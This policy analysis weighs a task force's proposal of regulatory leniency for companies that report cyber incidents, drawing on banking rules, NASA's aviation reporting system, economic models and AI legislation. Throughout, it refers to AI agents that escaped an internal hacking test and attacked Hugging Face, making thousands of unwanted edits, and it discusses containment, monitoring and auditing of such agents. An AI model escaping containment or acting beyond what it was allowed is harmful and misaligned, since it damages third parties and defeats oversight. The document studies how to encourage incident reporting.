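The bank's most urgent duty is to notify its federal banking regulators within 36 hours of determining that a serious enough incident has occurred, so the report on April 27 is in time. Banking Exchange's *Federal agencies approve cyber-attack rules for US banking system* wrongly counts the 36 hours from the incident itself, which would mean the deadline passed before anyone noticed the theft. Banks have had to comply with the notification rule since May 2022, and it appears to remain in force.

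The rule covers incidents that materially disrupt a bank's operations or services, or are reasonably likely to. A data theft that leaves the bank running normally might not qualify. Federal guidance from 2005 fills most of that gap. Under it, banks should notify their regulator as soon as possible when an intruder gets into sensitive customer information, and warn customers if misuse is reasonably possible.

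The unpatched flaw is a bigger problem. Federal guidelines on information security require each bank to keep a written security program suited to its size and risks. Crowell & Moring's *Newly Proposed Cyber Reporting Rules for Banking Organizations* dates the guidelines to 2001, and they too appear to be still in force. After a hacker took data on about 100 million people from Capital One in 2019, the bank's main regulator fined it $80 million for weaknesses in its program, though it gave the bank some credit for notifying customers and repairing the harm. The clearest benefit the recommendation could offer the invented bank is relief from a fine of this kind, though a much smaller one.

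Banking regulators can also act through the confidential rating their examiners give every bank. A worse rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums or delay a merger, so a bank that hopes to buy a competitor might care more about its rating than about a fine. The task force wanted operators protected from "punitive" action, but an examiner could reasonably say that lowering a rating isn't punitive, because ratings measure risk.

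The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. If the parent company decides this on Thursday, April 29, it has until Wednesday, May 5. The attorney general can delay the filing if it would endanger national security or public safety. Of the federal duties, this is the most likely to be repealed or narrowed. Five bank and securities groups asked the SEC to do one or the other on April 10, 2026, according to the legal blog freewritings.law. The requirement was still in force then, and finance representatives on the Government Accountability Office's panel counted it among their burdens in July.

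New York's Department of Financial Services has its own cybersecurity regulation, and the last parts of a major update took effect in November 2025. The bank must report an incident within 72 hours and fix vulnerabilities in a timely way, starting with the riskiest. In 2021 the department fined a mortgage lender $1.5 million, partly for failing to report a breach. Federal agencies can't waive these requirements. But the regulation already requires the department to consider cooperation and good faith when it sets a penalty, so the bank's quick report should help it in New York whatever federal agencies do.

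Every state also has a law on notifying people whose data has been stolen. Since December 2024, New York's law has required notice within 30 days of discovery, which gives the bank until May 26. Other states' laws cover customers who live there, although many accept a notice sent under the federal banking rules. State attorneys general can seek penalties for late notices.

Those notices will probably bring lawsuits, which no agency can waive. Capital One paid $190 million to settle its customers' class action, more than twice its fine. Unlike a developer, the invented bank can rely on a federal law that lets it give privileged documents to its banking regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. Sharing them with the FDIC is therefore less likely to help the customers' lawyers, though they can still demand the underlying logs and emails.

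| Duty or exposure | Who enforces it | Does the recommendation reach it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to banking regulators within 36 hours | FDIC and Federal Reserve | Yes, but the bank reported on time, so there is nothing to forgive | The duty to report |
| Federal data-safeguard guidelines | FDIC and Federal Reserve | Yes, if they adopt it | Orders to fix the systems, and probably a worse rating |
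| Public disclosure within four business days | SEC | Yes, if the SEC adopts it | The duty to file, and shareholder suits |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation | New York Department of Financial Services | No | All of it |
| State breach-notice laws | State attorneys general | No | All of it |
| Customers' class actions | Courts | No | All of it, probably the largest cost |

The bank might also have to report the attack to CISA within 72 hours if CIRCIA's final rule is in effect by then. The 2015 Act would protect the bank when it warned other banks about the flaw, if Congress has renewed the Act.

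Even if federal agencies cooperated fully, the bank would bear most of its likely costs. It has to notify customers and New York anyway, so it can't avoid those costs by keeping quiet with the FDIC. But leniency still has value, because the bank can decide how much to tell its federal regulators, and federal penalties matter a lot to that decision.

### Forgiving the flaw and excusing the report

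An agency could forgive the bank for leaving the flaw open, or it could excuse the bank from reporting the theft. Both would ease the bank's liability, but forgiving the flaw could make the bank more willing to tell the government about the attack, while excusing it from reporting would let it withhold that information.

An agency that wants information should keep punishing late reports while forgiving some of what timely reports reveal. The bank would have less reason to hide the unpatched flaw if the FDIC forgave it. Suspending the 36-hour reporting rule, however, would weaken the bank's incentive to report the theft. If it had waited until June to do so, the FDIC could fine it for the delay and withdraw any leniency for the flaw.

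The law required this bank to report, so leniency limited to "voluntary" reports might not help it. But the 36-hour rule prescribes no form or content, and a short phone call can satisfy it. The details that other banks need, such as which flaw the agent used and what commands it ran, mostly exceed what the rule requires. The FDIC could treat those details as voluntary and offer leniency in exchange for them.

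The SEC's rule informs investors, and the government hears about the incident from the bank anyway, so suspending the rule would not deprive the FDIC of any information. Suspension might even help if a public filing would alert other attackers while other banks were still installing the fix. Criminals have also used the rule to pressure victims. In 2023 a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

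But the industry wanted much more than a temporary pause. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the securities industry's trade association and the four banking groups, cites a petition that the same groups filed in May 2025, long before the summer's rogue agents. In April they also wanted to drop the annual description of how a company manages cyber risk and, if the SEC kept the rules, to get a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. A full repeal would hurt shareholders, because some of them would buy shares in the bank without knowing about the theft. A slightly broader power to delay filings would deal with the security problem and do shareholders less harm.

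### Whether the older standards are outdated

The task force claims that older standards may be outdated. For the hypothetical bank, the question is whether 16 days was too long to leave the flaw unfixed.

Neither the federal guidelines nor New York's regulation sets a number of days for fixing flaws, so the usual benchmarks come from elsewhere. In 2019 CISA gave federal civilian agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet and 30 days for the next most serious category. In 2021 it set a default of two weeks for newly identified flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The payment card industry's standard allows a month for critical fixes. The bank was a day or two late by the shorter deadlines and comfortably on time by the longer ones.

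Attackers now move much faster than those deadlines. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before AI agents could do much of the work. Once a fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. AI models can make that comparison quickly and then write the attack.

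Defenders haven't sped up to match. Cantwell and Rounds wrote that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. They also wrote that in October 2026, AI found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software behind millions of websites. Some governments and companies took their websites offline to install the fixes. A bank can take a marketing page offline more easily than the system that runs its accounts.

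The task force has a point about the benchmarks, since a bank can now meet them and still lose data. The law itself is less clearly out of date, because the federal guidelines require banks to adjust their programs as technology and threats change. They probably require faster fixes in 2027 than they did in 2019.

How much the argument helps a bank depends on how long the bank waited to install the fix. If the agent had struck two days after the fix came out, the bank would probably have broken no rule, so there would be no penalty to waive. If the flaw had been open for three months, the bank would have failed to meet the old standards as well as any new one. Equifax, a credit bureau, left a critical flaw open for more than two months in 2017, although its own policy called for a fix within 48 hours. It later agreed to pay at least $575 million, and no AI was involved. The argument matters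 most for cases like the 16-day delay, where the bank followed a schedule that examiners had long accepted but attackers had since made unsafe.

Even if 16 days was reasonable, that doesn't explain why leniency should depend on reporting. The bank would deserve no fine for taking that long, whether or not it called the FDIC promptly, though it might deserve one for calling late. The better argument for tying leniency to a report is that fear of penalties discourages banks from reporting. That applies to careless banks too, since they have the most to hide.

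A regulator that thought its benchmarks were outdated would also replace them. For example, it could expect a bank that can't install a critical fix within a day or two to disconnect the exposed system from the internet or block the known method of attack in the meantime. The senators asked for guidance along these lines, including ways to protect exposed systems immediately. Under such a standard, the hypothetical bank could have kept its end-of-month date for the fix but would have had to explain why it left the system exposed until then.

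## Whether waiving penalties brings more reports

The recommendation assumes that companies will report more incidents if agencies punish them less. The best-known evidence comes from aviation, where since the 1970s pilots have been able to avoid some penalties by reporting their own mistakes.

### How the aviation waiver works

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn everyone else's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, exists to spread such warnings, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

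The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes aviation's safety rules and punishes violations, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details. They stamp the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and return it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.

Under the current policy, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a report brings two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license as long as:

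- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

For example, a pilot who misreads a chart and flies too low can file a report the next day. If a controller noticed the mistake and told the FAA, the pilot can produce the stamped strip and keep flying. A pilot who broke the rule on purpose loses the waiver, but the FAA still can't use the report. Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA forwards them, with names attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

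### What the number of reports shows

The system averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. The total is over 2.3 million.

These numbers are good evidence that people in aviation are willing to use the system, but much weaker evidence about safety. The annual total fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. The FAA cautions that nobody verifies most of the reports, that many similar events go unreported, and that the data generally shouldn't be used to determine trends. NASA says the number of accidents prevented can't be known.

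A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation saw reports decline in a separate program, in which employees report to their own companies. The foundation thought that safety might have improved or that employees might have stopped taking part, according to the trade publication AIN (2025).

Individual fixes to hazards are better evidence that the reports are useful. In the 1970s, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned them 3,500 feet in areas where they might not clear the mountains. One of them learned in flight that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts since 1976, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

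### What happened when the rules changed

The clearest sign that protection from punishment matters comes from an earlier FAA program for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the program.

The FAA tried again in 1975 with a waiver, and received the reports itself. But pilots and controllers didn't trust an agency that could punish them, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by Reynard, who directed the NASA system. After NASA took over in 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold. The waiver was available before and after the change, so trust in the recipient probably explains much of the increase. Pilots' and controllers' organizations also began recommending the program at about that time, which must have helped.

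Eisenbraun drew this history largely from testimony to Congress in 1979, much of it given by organizations that wanted to keep the waiver, so the tenfold figure is only a rough guide.

In 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver so that a report protected only the person who filed it, instead of everyone involved in the incident, as before. People kept filing reports, and NASA's total rose from about 16,000 after the first three years to more than 297,000 by the mid-1990s. Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports against the people who sent them. The growth after 1979 is consistent with that view but can't prove it, because the FAA never withdrew the waiver completely.

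### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) models when someone who has caused harm will report it. A company that reports pays an amount r. A company that stays silent pays a larger amount, s, but only if the authorities find out, which happens with probability p. Silence therefore costs p × s on average, and the company reports if r is no higher than that.

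Suppose s is $10 million and p is 0.2, so silence costs an average of $2 million. A company that would pay $3 million after reporting stays silent, while one that would pay $1 million reports. If p falls to 0.05, silence costs an average of only $500,000, and both companies stay silent.

An agency could get a report from the company facing $3 million by cutting r to below $2 million. It could also keep r at $3 million and raise either the penalty for concealment to just over $15 million or the chance of discovery to just over 30 percent. The recommendation works mainly by lowering r.

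Waiving federal penalties also lowers only part of r, which includes lawsuits, state penalties and lost customers as well as federal fines. If $2.5 million of the company's $3 million comes from lawsuits, waiving the whole federal fine still leaves r above $2 million, and the company doesn't report. If half of the $3 million is a federal fine, waiving it lowers r to $1.5 million, and the company reports.

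The model can also be roughly applied to the 75 percent discount considered earlier for an attacked bank. If the fine were the bank's only cost, and it would pay the full fine if caught concealing the attack, it would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was at least 25 percent. If concealment doubled the fine, a 12.5 percent chance would be enough.

Real companies don't know p this precisely. A cautious company might report even when r is slightly higher than p × s, because it prefers a certain loss to a gamble. A manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers the incident may care very little about s.

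### Whether leniency makes companies careless

A company that expects to pay less after an incident has less reason to prevent one. Kaplow and Shavell respond that a company planning to stay silent never expected to pay the full penalty. In the example, it expected to pay $2 million on average, not $10 million. If the agency sets r just below $2 million, the company reports and has almost the same incentive to be careful as before. The agency also saves the cost of tracking down companies that come forward.

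A much lower r does weaken that incentive. Suppose a developer could spend $100,000 on better containment and so reduce the chance that an agent escapes from 10 percent to 4 percent:

| Expected cost of an escape | Average saving from better containment | Does the developer pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the developer stays silent) | $120,000 | Yes |
| $1.9 million (it reports, with slight leniency) | $114,000 | Yes |
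| $500,000 (it reports, with generous leniency) | $30,000 | No |

Both kinds of leniency produce a report, but under the generous kind there are more escapes to report.

Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, raised a practical version of this objection when he tried to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

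John Burton, the congressman who led the hearings, replied that about 28 percent of the lost cases failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA in time. He found problems with the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. The witnesses for pilots and controllers thought the system taught them enough about human error to justify a few abuses.

The model supports Bond's strongest objection, which was to waiving penalties for violations that other people had seen. The chance of discovery in those cases is close to 100 percent, so a full waiver sets r far below p × s and gives up deterrence for information the FAA would probably have obtained anyway. The 1979 compromise only partly addressed this. A pilot who knows that a controller saw the mistake can still file within 10 days and escape the fine, but the FAA can record the violation, and the pilot then can't use the waiver again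 for five years.

An agency dealing with cyber incidents could be stricter and refuse leniency to a company that reports only after learning that outsiders have found the incident. Otherwise a developer could wait to see whether anyone noticed its agent's break-in and file a report the day after a researcher published the evidence. It would then be no worse off than if it had reported at once, so it would have no reason to come forward first.

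### Who would receive the reports

The recommendation resembles the FAA's unsuccessful 1975 program more than NASA's, because the agencies promising leniency would be the same ones that can punish companies. No account of the advice mentions a neutral body to receive the reports. CISA would be the most natural choice because CIRCIA limits how other agencies can use reports sent to CISA. NASA's approach can work outside aviation, and the agency already runs a similar system for railroads.

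Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands of reports a month, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and a detailed account of an agent escaping from a hacking test might identify one of them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, notes that published data can also identify a company if the categories are so fine that some combinations are rare. Developers would therefore need a firm ban on using their reports in enforcement cases. Anonymity could give banks and water utilities more protection because there are thousands of them.

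Pilots also decide for themselves whether to report. In a company, an engineer may see an agent misbehave, but managers and lawyers usually decide whether to tell the government. The recommendation offers relief to the company, which does little for an engineer who mainly fears losing their job. NASA accepts reports from anyone, including mechanics and flight attendants, and an agency could similarly accept reports from engineers.

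### Which incidents leniency should cover

Aviation's waiver excludes accidents, so its record mostly supports leniency for near misses. A power company has a near miss when it finds a forgotten remote login before an attacker does, but the attack on Hugging Face was closer to an accident. The aviation record is therefore decent evidence for leniency toward companies that report vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence for leniency after a break-in.

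Kaplow and Shavell's model gives a reason to treat accidents and near misses differently. An airline can't hide a crash, so the government doesn't need to offer leniency to learn about it. But if nobody else saw a near miss, the chance of detection is close to zero, and the pilot will report it only if the penalty for doing so is also close to zero. Waiving the penalty weakens deterrence only slightly, because a pilot who stayed silent would expect almost no penalty anyway.

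Cyber incidents vary more than aviation accidents in how likely they are to come to light. A ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital is obvious, but a quiet theft of source code may never be discovered. Copying aviation's exclusion of accidents would therefore lose some valuable reports. An agency could instead reduce penalties most for the incidents that are least likely to be discovered without a report. The power company with the forgotten login would get a full waiver, while a bank that lost customer records would get a small reduction, because state law requires it to notify those customers anyway.

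A developer that hides an incident could well be discovered, since outsiders found several of the summer's incidents first. The penalty for silence is much less clear, because the October warning didn't specify the consequences. A developer that doubts they will come may expect little worse than embarrassment and possible lawsuits. In that case, the task force could probably get more reports by stating a penalty for concealment than by waiving a fine that few developers expect.

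The FAA's deadline runs from when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. A similar rule could make developers look for incidents they haven't found, because a developer that left clear evidence of a break-in unread in its logs for three months would no longer qualify for leniency.

### Research on reporting AI incidents

No study yet seems to have measured whether waiving penalties brings more reports of AI incidents. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly proposes this kind of protection or models related incentives.

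*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined two databases of AI incidents and inferred that incidents might go unreported because reporting to both was voluntary and came without incentives. That is plausible, but comparing two databases without incentives can't show how many reports an incentive would add.

Several papers favor requiring reports while protecting those who make them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on a review of reporting systems for cybersecurity threats and AI incidents, concluded that reporting may work better with safe harbors or other incentives. It suggested that a system could require reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes that India require reports of high-risk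 incidents and possibly shield companies that report in good faith from liability. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the European aviation rule, Regulation 376/2014, which provides for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and generally spares people punishment for honest mistakes.

In Kaplow and Shavell's framework, a company weighs the penalties it expects for staying silent against those it expects for reporting. The duty to report increases the first and the protection reduces the second, so together they can persuade a company to report when neither would alone. The agency can also offer less leniency when it combines them. The European example also suggests that the task force needn't limit leniency to voluntary reports.

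*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbor that would address the problem of unread logs more directly, because a company that never searched its logs would not qualify. A company could get a reduced penalty or immunity if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage reporting more than fear of regulators does, and the recommendation would leave the fear of negligence suits in place. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that companies and their insurers sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers and bury investigation findings so they don't become evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same with AI. It proposes disclosure mandates, clearer liability,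 and an easy way to send anonymized reports to a government database.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formally models how mandatory reporting affects a vendor's safety efforts. In the model, the vendor's extra incentive to reduce harm depends on the product ρμ, where ρ is the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a usable form and μ is the scale of the enforcement the vendor then faces. If the reporting duty is too narrow or the regulator rarely follows up, ρμ is small and reporting adds little to safety.

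Leniency could raise ρ but lower μ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it doubled ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 but cut μ from 10 to 4. The regulator would learn of twice as many incidents, but the product ρμ would fall from 2 to 1.6, so vendors would have less reason to prevent them. If μ fell only to 6, the product would rise to 2.4, and both reporting and care would improve. An agency therefore should not judge leniency only by how many reports it receives.

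The closest existing evidence on cyber incidents comes from the lapses of the 2015 Act, when companies that already shared information seem to have changed their behavior very little. The 12 months could provide the missing test of whether leniency brings more reports, if agencies kept the right records. A rise in reports alone would be weak evidence, because attacks by AI agents may also become more common. Agencies could instead take the incidents that outsiders uncovered and check what share the companies had already reported. If that share rose from two in ten to six in ten among companies offered leniency, and stayed flat among the rest, leniency would probably be the cause.

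## Reactions to the recommendation and what followed

Direct reactions to the recommendation seem to have been sparse. In the three weeks after November 12, the clearest ones came from journalists. Most of the companies, senators and experts with relevant views had spoken earlier or were discussing something broader. Other news may have drawn attention away from the recommendation. Flights were grounded nationwide the day after the meeting, Newsroom America reported. The recommendation also wasn't binding, so a bank or power company had little to respond to until its own regulator acted.

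The industry groups that had lobbied the SEC over its disclosure rule and Congress over the 2015 Act would probably welcome a year of leniency. But they had asked for lasting changes and may worry that a temporary policy would give Congress and the SEC an excuse to postpone them.

### Press coverage

Constantin, writing for the technology site The Next Web, presented the meeting as a response to AI agents that attack systems without human instruction. The recommendation is broader and covers cyber incidents in general. Whether a human directed the agent also makes little difference to the company attacked. If an agent copies a hospital's records, for example, the hospital owes its regulators the same explanation whether a criminal sent the agent or it escaped from a test.

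Constantin's sharpest remark was that without the 2015 Act, which was due to expire in December, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds", meaning a company's lawyers could stop its security staff from passing on warnings. This criticizes Congress more than the task force, which can't extend a statute.

LeMagIT was more hostile, with a headline that translates as "AI: the United States wants to let models play in peace". The mockery is fair only if the relief is for developers, whereas The Express Tribune describes it as relief for operators. The task force could probably have prevented LeMagIT's reading by stating plainly whether developers qualify.

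Uren's headline, *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, suggests nearly the opposite reaction, though the "phew" may be ironic. Judging by Newsroom America's summary, the CSIS newsletter listed what the task force wanted without taking a side.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI would gain a lot if the recommendation covered developers. It had set out its views on liability months earlier in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law. The proposal is dated June 2, about a month before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted developers to report critical safety incidents and to face enforceable consequences if they failed to. It also wanted liability rules to preserve accountability for severe harms and not provide "blanket safe harbors".

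A blanket safe harbor would protect a developer whatever it did, whereas the task force attached conditions to its leniency, such as good faith. OpenAI could therefore support or oppose the advice without contradicting its June position, because it never explained which narrower protections it would accept.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, considered liability the hardest part of OpenAI's plan to define. It argued that liability would give the plan's other obligations consequences, but that OpenAI had stated only a principle without turning it into a usable standard. Such a standard would have to specify, for example, whether 15,000 unwanted edits to a volunteer wiki are a severe harm, whether the victim must prove carelessness, and whether a developer that reports promptly owes less. In November, the task force took up a question close to the last of these.

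The reporting duty in OpenAI's June proposal also has a gap. It covers only incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The duty arguably applied if any of the models were already on sale, but a developer whose unreleased model escaped might not have to report it. The summer's incidents suggest that a reporting law should cover models in testing too.

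Some of the other proposals would affect how much protection federal leniency offers. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. If a federal law replaced them, federal officials could waive penalties that states now control, though private lawsuits would remain possible.

OpenAI also wanted to protect employees from retaliation when they report safety failures to regulators, but the November recommendation includes no such protection. OpenAI also asked for legal certainty so that developers could share threat intelligence and lessons from incidents with each other. The recommended year of leniency, at each agency's discretion, has a similar purpose but provides much less certainty.

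OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, on cybersecurity, followed on October 21. OpenAI asked governments to require developers, model hosting services, organizations that offer AI applications to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. It cited its investigations of the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

These requirements would apply before an incident, so they don't conflict with leniency afterwards. They might make leniency more important. If a clothing retailer had a new legal duty to secure its AI customer-service agent, it would have another violation to admit after a break-in, and so more reason to keep quiet about it.

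OpenAI has an interest in spreading these duties widely. Its agents got into Hugging Face partly with credentials that other people had left exposed, and a legal duty to protect credentials would let OpenAI share the blame with them. The request is still reasonable, because exposed credentials also help human attackers.

### The senators' letter and CISA's absence

Five days after the task force met, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Clayton about AI-enabled attacks. Their letter, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, shows what two influential senators thought the task force should be doing. It doesn't mention liability, incident reporting or the task force's advice, so it neither supports nor opposes that advice.

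They wanted the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, operators and federal agencies, and to produce a plan with measurable milestones. Their main requests were:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, should write security standards for the AI agents that defenders use. These would cover secure testing environments, limits on what an agent can access, and continuous monitoring.
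- Audits should assess whether organizations keep effective security controls in place.
- CISA should speed up the use of defensive AI tools by operators, so that they reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as large technology companies.
- A national "grand challenge" should use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and show that defenders can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting systems against it.

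The standards for testing environments are the most relevant to the summer's escapes, although the senators had defensive agents in mind and OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack. These standards could also make leniency safer, because an agency could forgive a developer that reported an escape from an environment that met NIST's standard and pursue one that had ignored it. Without such a standard, the agency has to judge each developer's precautions from scratch.

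The grand challenge would help companies like the hypothetical bank with the unpatched flaw. If AI tools could test the fix overnight, the bank would need less relief from liability. The senators also asked the task force to specify the resources and authorities the plan would need. The task force has no budget or statutory powers of its own, so much of the plan would depend on Congress or on agencies with spare funds.

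The senators' list of participants included CISA, which the White House had left off the task force. Experts warned Geller before the recommendation that CISA's absence could hamper work with operators, so they were criticizing the task force's membership, not its views on leniency.

The recommendation makes their criticism more important in one respect, because CISA has a central role under both CIRCIA and the 2015 Act. CISA has few fines to waive, so its absence hardly limits how much leniency the government can offer. But a water utility that reports a break-in only to its regulator may get leniency and still miss the legal limits on how agencies can use reports to CISA. If it tells only CISA, it gets those limits once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, but its regulator may not count that report toward leniency. CISA and the regulators could agree that a single report qualifies for both the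 leniency and the legal limits.

Cairncross partly makes up for the gap, because as national cyber director he could bring CISA into the work without giving it a seat.

### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress wanted to increase developers' liability. The most relevant proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In early December, it had one Republican backer and was still a discussion draft, a text that lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

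The attack on Hugging Face is almost exactly the case the draft describes. A law on unintended actions would remove the need to prove intent, which weakens a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. How much the law would help a victim depends especially on whether the victim would still have to show that the developer was careless.

The draft conflicts with the recommendation less than it first appears to. If an agent escapes from a developer and damages a power company's billing system, the regulator could waive the power company's fine, and the power company could still sue the developer for the cost of repairs. Together, the two policies would shift the cost of the attack from the victim to the company whose agent caused it. They would conflict only if the task force also meant to ease liability for developers.

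The draft also fits the administration's October position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House wanted lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted whether US law covered rogue agents. Eastland expected the reliance on liability to lead to disputes over who pays. A statute that settled the question would make lawsuits a more credible way to enforce safety.

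More liability could make developers less willing to report break-ins, though. Suppose a developer would owe a victim $2 million if its role in a break-in became known, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of that happening if it doesn't report. Staying silent would cost it $400,000 on average, compared with $2 million for reporting. Waiving a federal fine would not narrow that gap. To make reporting worthwhile, the law would need to add a penalty of at least $8 million for concealment, bringing the total for a developer caught hiding the break-in to at least $10 million.

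The draft would also get information by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI on June 27 might have seen the security alert that staff decided did not justify stopping a test. With evaluators in place, the government would depend less on what companies chose to tell it and would have less need to offer leniency in return.

Transformer compared the draft with two other proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would come too late to stop an agent that escapes during testing. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still face state penalties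 that federal agencies can't waive. OpenAI's June proposal would have the government evaluate models and recommend changes but not block a release.

None of these proposals was law as of December 4, and Congress had about a month left to pass them. Voters had elected a new Congress on November 3, nine days before the task force met. Bills that the old Congress doesn't pass lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. This also applies to the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend the federal hacking law to people who run AI agents. The elections did not change who runs the agencies, so officials who answer to Trump would still decide on leniency.

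More than ten of the twelve months of proposed leniency would fall under the new Congress. But most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, about ten months after the leniency was due to end. So for most of 2027, developers will probably face existing law, however the agencies decide to apply it.

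### The December deadlines

The task force's next public step concerned the accord. On December 3 its leaders met the six signatories and agreed on dates for commitments that had had none since September. Clayton, Michael, Kupor, Ferguson and Kratsios took part, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Stan's list of signatories has SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. Semafor broke the news, and the White House published the list that evening:

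| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

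Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", in a passage that Political Wire quoted. It does to some extent. The companies made their commitments publicly, with the chairman of the FTC in the room. The commitments are also easier to hold them to than general ones, because anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. But they remain voluntary and, as Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

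Somewhat oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. OpenAI's June proposal called for a common set of standards behind such audits, but under the December commitments each company sets its own. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its rules even if the rules are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology had raised a related doubt about OpenAI's plan for private assessors, suggesting that with only about five frontier labs, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently.

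No item on the list requires developers to report incidents to the government or to victims. The internal teams could still lead developers to give more early warnings than leniency would, because the teams might find the kind of incident that OpenAI missed for months. Once a team finds one, the company can no longer claim it did not know, and any legal deadline counted from discovery starts to run.

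The incident-reporting standards still had no public deadline of their own. Michael told the November meeting that he was making progress on them, but the December list doesn't include them. The task force's 120-day window closes on February 12, 2027, so it will have 12 days after the last deadline on the December list to judge what the companies have done and finish the reporting system.

It is unclear whether any agency had adopted the advice on leniency by early December. An agency could follow it by closing a case without announcing why, but that would do little to encourage other companies to report. If the 12-month period runs from the task force's statement, each month without published terms also uses up part of it.
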